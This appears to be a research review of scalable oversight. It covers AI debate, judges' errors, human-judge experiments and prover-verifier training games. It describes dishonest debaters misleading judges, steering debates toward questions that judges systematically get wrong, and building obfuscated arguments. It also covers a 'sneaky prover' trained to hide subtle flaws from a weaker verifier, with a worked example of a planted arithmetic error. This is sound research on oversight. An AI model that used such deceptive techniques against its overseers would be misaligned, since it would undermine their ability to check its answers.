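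*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes an informal debate about whether two classes of problems in theoretical computer science, P and BPP, are probably equal. The debaters could quote short passages from definitions on Wikipedia. The layperson judging the debate misunderstood the question and chose the liar. The honest debater could easily have corrected the misunderstanding, but didn't know what the judge was thinking and never did. In the next debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout. This can repair a simple misunderstanding if the judge notices being confused.

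Knowledge that comes from experience is harder to explain. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowing something through step-by-step reasoning from knowing it by generalising from many examples. Debate is designed to check step-by-step reasoning. An expert may be justifiably 90% sure of an answer but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could check. The expert's reasoning is short because it uses concepts that the expert trusts because they have worked before. To convince a layperson, the expert has to do without those concepts or justify them from simpler principles.

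An honest debater may therefore have to give an argument very different from the reasoning that led to the answer. Barnes and Christiano began to write out an honest argument for a physics problem about icebergs. After more than 20 statements, only one branch had reached a claim simple enough to judge. The honest side would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one of the other claims, and would have had to go back and discuss all the forces on the iceberg, including gravity and buoyancy in both water and air. Such an argument also makes obfuscation easier, because the intuition that gave the expert the right answer may not help find a mistake in an argument built from different concepts.

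Some conclusions are also hard to divide because the evidence matters only as a whole. In Irving and colleagues' simulation with chance events, for example, every step may look plausible even though the whole sequence is extremely improbable. Similarly, a debater can make only true statements that together give a false impression, which leaves an opponent who has to challenge one of them with no false statement to challenge. Barnes and Christiano propose letting the opponent challenge the step from the statements to the answer, by asking which answer is better in light of everything said in that round. The debaters can then argue about the misleading impression, but the judge still has to weigh the statements together, or the debaters have to find a way to divide that task as well.

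Small differences in probability cause a similar problem. Suppose a conclusion needs 30 independent steps. If each step is 98% likely to be true, the conclusion has about a 55% chance of being true. If each is 99.99% likely, the chance is 99.7%. Few people could distinguish 98% from 99.99% for any single step, yet almost the whole disagreement depends on that difference. In one honest physics argument with about 30 statements, the largest disagreement at the end of any branch was between nearly 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

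Simply picking a winner makes this worse. Suppose the honest debater says a claim is 98% likely and the dishonest one says 99.99%. Such claims will be true 98% of the time, and the dishonest debater will look more accurate each time they are. Barnes and Christiano therefore propose scoring debaters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The dishonest debater then scores about 0.02 points more than the honest one when the claim is true but about 5.3 less when it is false, which averages to about 0.09 less. This removes the reward for exaggeration, but someone still has to find out whether the claim was true.

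Prover-estimator debate handles part of the problem by having Bob give probabilities for combinations of subclaims, so he can say that two claims are each plausible but cannot both be true. But this protocol and the one by Li and colleagues both start with a rule for combining the subclaims. Li and colleagues assume a fairly simple rule that everyone has agreed to in advance, such as accepting whatever most of the papers support. People often disagree about the rule itself. A large trial may deserve more weight than ten small ones, or a witness may be convincing only because several small details fit together. The debaters could debate the rule, but they would then need another rule for combining the subclaims in that debate.

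No existing protocol can verify an answer whose only support is a learned intuition that the system cannot turn into an argument of manageable length. Nor can the protocols efficiently confirm a true conclusion when every argument for it is unstable, unless a program or the judge can check an entire argument. For learned intuitions, Barnes and Christiano suggest looking for reasons to trust how a model generalises from its training data, instead of verifying each answer by debate. Under this different method of oversight, people would understand even less of the reasoning behind an individual answer.

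### Whether people are good enough judges

Even when an argument divides perfectly into smaller parts, a person has to make the final judgement and may get it wrong. Developers can reduce random errors by asking several people and combining their answers, but this doesn't correct systematic errors. If a question misleads almost everyone in the same way, asking more people only makes the wrong answer look more certain, and a debater can learn to steer the debate towards such questions.

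Irving and Askell use majority voting to illustrate how a procedure can amplify both good and bad judgement. When people judge independently and are equally accurate, the majority is more accurate than each individual only if individuals are right more than 50% of the time. If each person has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 68% of the time in a group of five and about 98% in a group of 101. If each has a 40% chance, those figures fall to about 32% and 2%.

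Irving and Askell suggest that debate backfires when judges fall below some threshold of ability, but they call this only an intuition and say it is unclear which side of the threshold people are on. The threshold may be much less sharp, with a wide range of ability in which debate helps with some arguments and harms with others. If the threshold varies enough between questions, even strong judges could fall below it on many of them.

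Irving and Askell see some reasons for hope. A judge can follow an argument they could never have thought of, check whether it is consistent, and look up facts they wouldn't have known to look for. Pointing out a bias may also be enough to get someone to correct it. In one experiment, economists sent about 5,000 résumés in response to job advertisements, and otherwise identical applicants received different numbers of replies depending on whether their names sounded White or African American. The bias affected employers' decisions partly because nobody had to state it. Irving and Askell imagine a debate about whether to call an applicant back. A debater who argued against someone because of their name would sound obviously racist, and at least some judges would reject the argument.

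People may also be able to learn to judge better. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and who stayed accurate for years. Brief training in probability improved ordinary forecasters' accuracy for at least a year. Irving and Askell hope that a similar programme could find or train "superjudges". It would need many questions with known answers. It would help oversee advanced AI only if people who judged those questions well also judged well on questions nobody can answer independently. Expertise often doesn't transfer between fields. Skill at judging arguments might transfer better, but that would need testing.

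The main reason for doubt, which Steiner gave, is that a powerful search for winning arguments will find any weak points in people's judgement. For example, a judge with strong confirmation bias may accept misleading evidence and then refuse to hear why it is misleading, so an honest opponent cannot correct the mistake. Testing judges on arguments by untrained debaters would miss this problem. Such tests could show that honesty usually wins but would provide little evidence about the best dishonest strategy.

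Researchers also disagree about how much any method of this kind can achieve. In a debate with Irving on scalable oversight at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, Yudkowsky said he expected the alignment of superhuman AI to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions", and Irving signalled strong disagreement (*Transcript*, transcribed by the LessWrong user gustaf, 2026). Better judges would remove one reason for Yudkowsky's pessimism, but institutions would still have to select them, use them properly and act on their verdicts.

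### Allowing for errors in unknown places

Irving's optimism doesn't depend on people always being right. In 2025, while at UK AISI, he published *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, on how a debate could remain safe if people are predictably wrong about some questions and nobody knows which. AISI's safety case sketch and Anthropic's research agenda had both identified such errors as a weak point of debate.

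One model of debate assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share of questions, ε. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Before the debate, Bob chooses a rule that marks up to a share ε of the questions as unreliable. Whenever the debate puts one of these questions to a person, Bob can replace the answer with anything he likes. If both sides have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive errors on any set of questions within that limit.

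Say there are 10,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can mark 100 of them. Suppose Alice's case depends on 1,000 of these questions and she needs more than half of them to support her. If 700 do, she is safe, because Bob can overturn only 100 and she still has 600. But if her case depends on 40 questions, he can mark all of them and defeat her, even if people would have answered every one correctly. As with obfuscated arguments, the remedy favours conclusions with much more evidence than they need.

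A commenter on the post thought this would make many true claims impossible to establish. The commenter's example was whether a particular computer program ever stops. Only a tiny share of possible questions about programs are relevant to this one, so Bob could mark every relevant one and stay well below the limit. Alice would then lose unless she could prove the answer without help.

It also isn't clear which questions the 1% should refer to. If it refers to the questions people ordinarily answer, skilled debaters might steer nearly every debate into the 1% that people get wrong. It could instead refer to the questions that trained debaters ask, which developers can observe. But developers would then have to assume that people are nearly always right even about questions a debater may have chosen to exploit their mistakes. Irving presents both options as assumptions that need justification.

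A rule that classifies every possible question would be far too large for Bob to write down. Irving suggested saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate and asking Cliff whether to reject each question as it comes up. Resetting Cliff every time keeps the answers consistent, and checking a random sample of questions shows whether Cliff rejects too many. But Cliff would have to anticipate the whole debate to choose well. Irving considered building the rule gradually during the debate, but different branches can ask the same questions, and he didn't know how to divide the permitted rejections between them. He was also unsure how much of the result would hold for debaters with limited computing power.

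Finally, someone has to choose ε. Another commenter asked how an experiment could measure it without correct answers to compare with people's. A respondent suggested giving a sample of questions to larger teams with more expertise and time, which would reveal at least some of the ordinary judges' errors, though not any that the experts share. The respondent also suggested raising ε until the system could no longer make progress on its task, then lowering it a little. They conceded that this "isn't amazing", since it sets the allowance for human error by how much the system can tolerate while remaining useful, and people may make more errors than that.

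## Experiments with human judges

A theorem can establish how much of an argument a judge has to check, but finding out how people judge real arguments requires experiments. Most of these experiments measure only judges' accuracy, so they cannot show whether the judges understood the debate.

### Experts before a layperson

The earliest attempts were informal. In the debate about P and BPP, the layperson misread the question and chose the liar, partly because of a precaution against nonverbal clues. Human liars may hesitate or avoid eye contact, which an AI system might not do. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* explains that the experimenters therefore wrote out the debate with very little input from the layperson, then showed the transcript to several others. Because the layperson had so little input, the honest debater did not find out about the misreading.

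In the next debate, a judge asked questions throughout. The topic was how fast a quantum computer could solve satisfiability problems, which involve finding out whether any combination of inputs makes a logical circuit output "true". The liar said the time needed grows with the square of the number of inputs, and the honest debater said it probably grows exponentially. The judge asked what the difference was, and learned that with 100 inputs the first formula gives 10,000 and the second gives a far larger number.

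The debaters then argued about an algorithm the liar had proposed. Each could quote one sentence from Wikipedia, and the honest debater chose one saying that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1. In quantum mechanics, a probability is the square of a number called an amplitude, and the liar's algorithm took a little from one amplitude and added it to another. Suppose the amplitudes are 0.6 and 0.8, whose squares add up to 1. Moving 0.06 from the second to the first gives 0.66 and 0.74, whose squares add up to about 0.98. Someone who knows no quantum mechanics can check this arithmetic with a calculator.

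All the judges identified the liar, including several who only read the transcript. Irving and Askell offer the debate as an illustration rather than data, and they asked the judges only for verdicts, confidence and comments. But the debate suggests that a layperson can settle a technical dispute once they understand the question and the debaters have reduced their disagreement to arithmetic.

### Judges who could look at the story

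Larger experiments need many suitable questions. Researchers at New York University took theirs from QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for either a right or a wrong answer to a question about a story. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three short excerpts from the story. The 194 judges, recruited online, had 90 seconds to choose between two answers. Depending on the condition, they had access to the story alone, the story and the excerpts for both answers, or the story, the excerpts and the arguments.

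About half the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the excerpts as well, and 71.7% with the excerpts and arguments. The order was the same on the other questions, so the excerpts helped but the arguments did not. In a survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had come to distrust the arguments and ignored them. Judges were about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for every ten extra words in its argument, although the arguments for right answers were no longer than those for wrong ones.

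Perhaps the arguments failed because nobody answered them. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added a round of counter-arguments. They also kept only the better half of their 32 judges, gave them five minutes per judgement and let them abstain. These are the final judgements:

| What judges saw besides the story | Reward for abstaining when unsure | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
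|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpts | Weak | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Excerpts, arguments and counter-arguments | Weak | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Excerpts | Strong | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Excerpts, arguments and counter-arguments | Strong | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments made no significant difference to how often judges were right or wrong. Like the first study, this one measured verdicts and did not test whether judges understood the arguments.

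One question is about the main concern of an alien ship. The right answer is that it wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one adds that the masters are bounty hunters. The debater arguing for the wrong answer quotes the ship saying that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged, and suggests this is typical of bounty hunters. The counter-argument is that the story never mentions bounty hunters. A judge with the story open could search for "bounty hunters" and would hardly need either argument.

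### Judges who could not see the story

Michael and colleagues withheld the story from their judges, who saw only the debaters' statements and any quotations from the story that the debaters chose to include. The software highlighted exact quotations, so judges knew they were genuine. The debaters were people, including 12 undergraduates from the university's debating team. Each could write 750 characters per turn, of which 250 could be quotations. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop, but lost a few points for each extra round.

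Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared to 74% of 96 consultancies with human consultants. The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds instead of 4.0, and revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was poor at using the story, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated something it had already quoted, compared with 3% for people. It was also poor at defending false answers. Judges were right 74% of the time when the GPT-4 consultant defended the true answer and 87% of the time when it defended the false one. When human consultants defended the false answer, judges were right 60% of the time.

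The main measure was again the verdict, but Michael and colleagues also reread the debates in which the judge was wrong and recorded what had happened. Their percentages correspond to 24 debates, many of which had more than one problem:

| Problem | Debates |
|---|---|
| The honest debater left out important evidence | 11 |
| The judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater | 9 |
| The dishonest debater played on the judge's false intuition | 7 |
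| The judge stopped after one round | 6 |
| The judge misread the question | 4 |
| Even an attentive judge would have found the debate hard to follow | 1 |

Only one of the 24 debates was incomprehensible in the ordinary sense. In most of the others, the judge could probably have understood the decisive argument but didn't notice it, didn't wait for it or never received it. This is useful evidence about understanding, but the table covers only wrong verdicts, so it omits any judge who misunderstood the debate and still picked the right answer.

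*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) repeated the hidden-story experiment with stronger AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model without access to the story picked the one it rated most persuasive. Debates and consultancies both had three rounds and at most 900 words. The researchers recruited 30 judges and kept 21, based on how well the judges agreed with each other and explained their verdicts.

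Judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy, while people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. These percentages measure only whether the verdicts were correct. When judges were wrong after a debate, the most common reason was that the honest debater had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

Khan and colleagues also tested how making the systems more persuasive affected accuracy, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. More persuasive debaters made verdicts more accurate, because they improved more at defending true answers than false ones. More persuasive consultants made verdicts less accurate. This fits Michael and colleagues' finding that replacing GPT-4 with skilled people as debaters and consultants raised accuracy in debates and lowered it in consultancies.

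Allowing human judges to ask questions did not improve their accuracy in Khan and colleagues' debates. Asking questions had seemed essential in the expert debates, where the judge needed help understanding the words in the question being debated. Most readers can understand a question about a character in a story without help.

### Why the hidden story may have mattered

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why their debates helped when Parrish and colleagues' did not. Their debates could continue until the judge was satisfied, their judges could ask questions, and the gap in knowledge between judge and debaters was larger. Khan and colleagues' results make it less likely that the first two are essential, since their judges did just as well with fixed three-round transcripts, without being able to ask questions.

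The gap in knowledge remains a good explanation. A judge who can skim the story may reasonably prefer it to an argument that has an even chance of being misleading, while a judge who cannot see the story has to rely on the debaters.

But the comparison conditions also differed. In the studies by Parrish and colleagues, judges who saw no arguments still saw the excerpts both sides had chosen, so they already had much of what a debate provides. In a consultancy, the judge sees only the evidence one side chooses. The results are therefore compatible, since people may benefit greatly from evidence chosen by two opponents and much less from the arguments around it. To separate these effects, researchers would have to hide the story and show some judges both sides' quotations without arguments. Michael and colleagues did not include this condition, and neither did Khan and colleagues in their main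 comparison with human judges.

Genuine quotations also give the judge something to check. Khan and colleagues expect that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the false answer is true. But a genuine quotation proves only that the words appear in the text. The ship's remark about its masters, for example, is genuine but doesn't mention bounty hunters.

A quotation cannot show that something never happens in a story, such as that bounty hunters never appear. A judge who cannot see the story has to reason that if there were a passage with bounty hunters, the other debater would have quoted it. Michael and colleagues think judges did reason this way. Debaters quoted less per round than consultants did, perhaps because a claim becomes more credible when the opponent doesn't challenge it, even without further evidence. If so, the judge is relying on the opponent's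 skill as well as on the text.

### Judges with opinions of their own

Little-known stories are convenient test material because judges have no views about them. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge began by giving each answer between a 45% and a 55% chance of being correct. People who judge debates about health or politics usually start with an opinion.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change, with judges who held either mainstream or sceptical beliefs. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, citing reference sources, and the judge could question either copy after each round. The comparison condition was consultancy with GPT-4o. Judges gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after, and explained their final verdict in writing. These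 explanations may show whether judges understood the arguments, whereas accuracy depends only on the verdict. Carro and colleagues, who based part of their own study's design on this experiment, report that debate outperformed consultancy. They also report that people's accuracy improved less than in their own study.

People may also have opinions about the AI system itself. In most debate experiments, each side is equally likely to be right, so judges gain nothing by blindly trusting one of them. In practice, people often know that a model is usually right. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5 about difficult questions in law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. The model alone was right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for people who chatted with it and 73% for those who also saw a short argument for each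 answer. Both groups could have been at least as accurate, with much less work, by copying the model's answers.

The arguments in that experiment did not respond to each other, so it is closer to the first study by Parrish and colleagues than to a real debate. Its main lesson is that when a model is usually right, an oversight method has to do better than simply trusting it, and has to find the cases in which it is wrong. Recchia and colleagues' larger experiment shows how difficult this can be. Its 106 participants researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong. This experiment also measured verdicts and confidence, but not understanding.

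### Supersonic aircraft and mirror life

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published the largest recent experiment with human judges on debate and prior belief, which included 507 judgements. Their questions covered ten technologies that most people know little about, such as 3D-printed organs and "mirror" molecules, which are mirror images of the molecules in living things. For each technology, they wrote one true and one false general claim, plus ten pairs of more specific statements.

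For instance, a participant would first say whether people had ever developed supersonic aircraft. They would then choose between two statements: that in the 1970s the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, or that it funded research but gave up because such flights weren't viable. Next, they would read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and choose again. The debate had three rounds, and each debater could write up to 100 words per round. Each participant read only one debate. In the consultancy condition, participants questioned a single copy of the model instead.

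| What participants did | People | Right before | Right after | Average confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 and 73 |
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 and 68 |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 and 57 |
| Read a debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 56 and 66 |
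| Read a debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 63 and 71 |

Of the 92 people who simply read a debate, 19 changed from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 changed the other way, a statistically significant improvement. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, 16 changed to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, yet their confidence rose by 16 points on a 100-point scale. Nobody had challenged the consultant's claims, and these judges seem to have trusted the explanations because they were fluent.

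The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% probably overstates the usual effect. The people in this group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing, so they had more room to improve. The two groups who later discussed the question had also read debates in the same way, and improved by 11 and 4 points. Across all three groups, which included 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 people changing to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one. Chance is very unlikely to explain that difference, but about four in ten people still chose the false statement.

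Debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but not most of them. Among the 45 people in the simple debate condition who began with the false general belief, the share who chose the right specific statement rose from 20.0% to 44.4%. Among the 47 who began with the true belief, it rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change was statistically significant on its own.

These judges did much worse than the 88% that Khan and colleagues reported, although the AI debaters were newer and far more capable. One likely reason is that the judges could check almost none of the debaters' claims. The debaters had no highlighted quotations, and the researchers told participants not to look anything up. In one debate, the honest side said that Concorde, a supersonic airliner, began commercial service in 1976. The dishonest side replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. Both statements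 are easy to understand, but a judge who had never heard of Concorde could only guess which side was inventing its facts. The tasks and judges also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of quotations.

### A question the debate did not answer

In one condition, Carro and colleagues asked people about something related to the debate but not discussed in it. After reading about American policy in the 1970s, for example, a participant might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Participants could work out the answer if they had learned from the debate that supersonic airliners existed, but not if they had only memorised the winning statement.

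This test comes closer to measuring understanding than most of the others. People were right 58.4% of the time, almost exactly as often as those who answered the debated question. Carro and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the benefit carries over. But the result was not significantly above chance (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%). The difference between the two conditions could plausibly be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction, so the similar scores are weak evidence that people learned equally well from both.

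Even a clearly positive result would show only modest understanding. The researchers required the debaters to argue consistently for their general claim, so a participant who remembered that supersonic airliners existed could pass without remembering any reason to believe it.

### Confidence, votes and discussion

If judges know when they have understood, developers could improve accuracy by using only the verdicts that judges feel sure about. This worked well in the hidden-story experiments, where Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts with less than 75% confidence. That left 65% of the questions, and 94% of the remaining verdicts were right.

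Filtering verdicts by confidence worked less well for Carro and colleagues. Accuracy was 61.3% across all the verdicts they examined and 75.0% among the 27.6% with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Michael and colleagues' judges were also overconfident. When they were at least 95% sure after a human debate, they were right 88% of the time. Confidence therefore gives some indication of accuracy, but how much depends on the task and the format, and the consultancy results show that confidence can rise while accuracy falls.

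Combining several judges helped more. Carro and colleagues formed 72 artificial groups of three people who had read the same debate, then counted each group's votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both improvements were significant, but they come from the same people as the earlier results, so they do not independently confirm those results.

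The final figures are close to 64.8%, the accuracy expected from a majority vote of three people who are each right 60% of the time and make independent mistakes. These experiments did not include a debater skilled at misleading nearly everyone in the same way, so they give little idea of how well voting would work against one.

Talking to each other made people more confident but not more accurate. Groups of two to four exchanged messages for 3 to 10 minutes, and the share who were right went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. After discussion with two AI models, each arguing for one of the answers, people's confidence rose from 71 to 76, but the increase in their accuracy, from 54.3% to 57.1%, was not significant. Many people presumably felt that they understood the question better after these discussions.

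### When models judge in place of people

Developers would need far more verdicts to train a system than they could practically collect from people, so they often use a weaker model as the judge. They can learn about human judges this way only if the model responds to arguments similarly to how people do.

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the results for model judges roughly followed those for human judges. The models were right 48% of the time without help, 54% after a consultancy and 76% after a debate. People were more accurate in each condition, at 60%, 78% and 88%, but both were most accurate after a debate.

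Carro and colleagues' model judges responded much less consistently. The table gives their accuracy when they received no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

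Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant. Debate did not significantly help any of the three small open models, including Gemma.

All the larger models were more accurate after the debate than the human participants, so the results do not show that models are worse judges than people. The models probably knew many of the facts from their training and so had little to learn from the debate. Khan and colleagues' model judges had more to gain because they could not see the story. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help mainly when it gives the judge missing information, and less when the judge has to give up an existing belief.

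To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers instructed some models to hold the false general claim. After a debate, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 judges with this instruction fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, while that of Gemini 2.5 Pro judges rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, and that of people who really held the false belief rose from 20.0% to 44.4%. The instructions told the models to answer from the assigned point of view but to change their minds if they found strong reasons, so a model that refused to change may have been playing its part. The results are therefore weak evidence of how firmly models hold real beliefs, but they show that a model assigned a mistaken belief is not a reliable substitute for a person who holds one.

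When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 in a panel had to agree on an answer, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer. In three-judge panels, they abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones (25.8% against 17.7%), although the difference was not significant. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that had different models and assigned personalities.

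A developer could use a model judge to check facts the model already knows and learn nothing about whether people could follow the debate. If the developer also trained debaters against that judge, the debaters would learn what persuades the model. The developer would need to have people judge at least some of the same debates before using the results as evidence about human judgement.

### Debaters who had not learned to win

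Irving and Askell wanted experiments to test whether the winning strategy in debate is honest. They warned that honesty could look stronger than it is if the debaters had little practice at lying.

The main experiments with human judges show how people judge competent arguments, but a system trained to win might produce very different ones, and none of the experiments rules this out. Michael and colleagues' human debaters had experience of competitive debating, but the researchers acknowledge that these debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies or given up too easily. Khan and colleagues chose the most persuasive of 16 arguments, which is a limited search among arguments the model would have written anyway. Carro and colleagues only prompted Claude Opus 4.5. The AI debaters in all of these experiments had already received training that encourages honesty, which may have weakened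 the side defending the false answer.

The gap in ability was also a gap in knowledge. Hiding a story from the judge gives the debaters information the judge lacks, but the judge can understand it once someone quotes it. Carro and colleagues' questions were difficult because they concerned unfamiliar facts, and none required a long chain of reasoning. A much more capable system might rely on an argument that the judge could not follow even with every fact available. Michael and colleagues raise this possibility and hope that judges would then report being unsure. They saw no serious problem with obfuscated arguments, but questions about short stories give a debater little material for building one. The experiments therefore mainly test whether people can find the truth among claims they understand, and provide very little evidence about arguments near the limit of what people can comprehend.

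The samples are also small. The 10-point advantage in Michael and colleagues' human debates only just reached statistical significance, with 19 participants taking turns as debaters and judges. The two best judges got all 36 of their human debates right, so a slightly different group could have produced a noticeably different average. Khan and colleagues collected 953 judgements in their final test, but from only 21 carefully selected people. Carro and colleagues recruited many more people but obtained one main verdict from each, and the true rate behind their 57.6% could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 68%.

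Accuracy alone does not show why judges were right, even in a large sample. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues that had seemed to show successful oversight, because people who chatted with a model answered factual questions better than either people or the model did alone. People who got the answer right had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who got it wrong, an average of 4.5 against 5.6, and accuracy was highest when they had sent none. Many may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest, without assessing its arguments.

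## Training experiments: what models write when a weaker reader decides their reward

When a weaker model decides the reward during training, researchers can see what models learn to write to convince a less capable reader. In one such experiment, people also tried to check the results.

### Two provers and a small verifier

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems with known answers. They used a prover-verifier game, an idea other researchers proposed in 2021. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores each one by how likely it seems to be correct. The prover has two roles. In the helpful role, it should write correct solutions that score highly. In the sneaky role, it should write solutions that score highly but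 have a wrong answer, and it is instructed to hide a subtle flaw in them.

Ideally, the game would end with two properties:

- Completeness: the helpful prover's solutions are always correct, and the verifier always accepts them.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

No real model achieves either perfectly, so the researchers looked for approximate versions. Both properties concern checking rather than understanding.

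Training runs in rounds:

1. The researchers train a verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using solutions from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They train a prover, by reinforcement learning, to convince this verifier in both roles.
3. They add the new prover's solutions to the verifier's training material and start again with a fresh verifier and prover.

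The prover writes several solutions to each problem. Let *V*′ be the amount by which the verifier's score for a solution exceeds the average for that group. The reward is then

- *V*′ if *V*′ is positive and the solution fits the role (correct for the helpful prover, wrong for the sneaky one)
- −*V*′ if *V*′ is positive and the solution does not fit the role
- −1 if *V*′ is zero or negative

Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions, and the verifier scores them 3 above, 1 above, 1 below and 3 below the average. If the first is wrong and the second is correct, their rewards are −3 and 1. The other two each get a reward of −1, even if they are correct. A correct solution therefore gets a positive reward only if the verifier finds it more convincing than the prover's average solution.

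A reward that put fitting the role ahead of being convincing worked less well. The researchers suspect that the two roles developed such different styles that the verifier could learn to tell which role was writing without checking the mathematics.

The flaws in the sneaky prover's solutions became harder to see. In an early round, one of its successful solutions discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" at length. By the fourth round, its solutions included one to a problem about two flatmates who need to paint 1,150 square feet, using paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. The solution adds up the areas correctly, but states that 1,150 divided by 400 is 3.25, rounds this up to four gallons and charges each flatmate $100. The correct result is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each flatmate owes $75. The rest of the solution is sound and clearly explained.

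### What people could check in 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 people to judge whether a model's solutions were correct, within 45 seconds each, and collected almost 16,000 judgements. Before any reinforcement learning, people could reliably tell correct solutions from wrong ones. After the model was trained with rewards only for correct answers, people judged its solutions more slowly and noticeably less accurately. The model had started to solve each problem in several ways, and later in training its solutions were largely unintelligible.

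People checked the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately from round to round. By the end, they could check them about as well as the original model's solutions, although the prover now solved many more problems. The original model had learned from human-written mathematics, so the game seems to have preserved the model's readable style while its accuracy improved.

The evidence about the sneaky prover is weaker. In a pilot study, ten people had one minute per solution, and their accuracy started fairly high but fell as the models' training progressed. They saw solutions from the training rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. If training did cause the drop, it made honest solutions easier to check but dishonest ones harder to catch.

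The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax With Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the figures as 60% and 80%. The OpenAI team calls this loss a legibility tax and thinks its experiment may overstate it, because the same text had to serve as both the prover's working and its explanation.

The results also depended on how weak the verifier was. The game worked with verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size, measured by the computing power used in training. With a verifier ten times smaller than the smallest of these, the prover learned to write nonsense. Asked for the age of someone's father, it wrote repeatedly that it would define some useful concepts, then answered 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool,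 perhaps because the sneaky prover could easily predict its mistakes. The researchers could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

### A separate translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem in whatever way works best and training a second model to turn the first model's working into a readable justification. They also worried that forcing a model's own working to be readable might teach it to hide its intentions.

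Kim and Lee built a version of this in February 2026. They first trained a solver for correct answers only and then left it unchanged. A translator had to rewrite each solution, without changing the final answer, so that a smaller verifier could check it. They also told a sneaky translator the correct answer, and it tried to write convincing solutions with a wrong answer.

| Model | Correct answers on 1,024 test problems |
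|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. But the comparison with the ordinary game may exaggerate the benefit, because the prover in that game had to write its proof without working privately first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the prover's low score.

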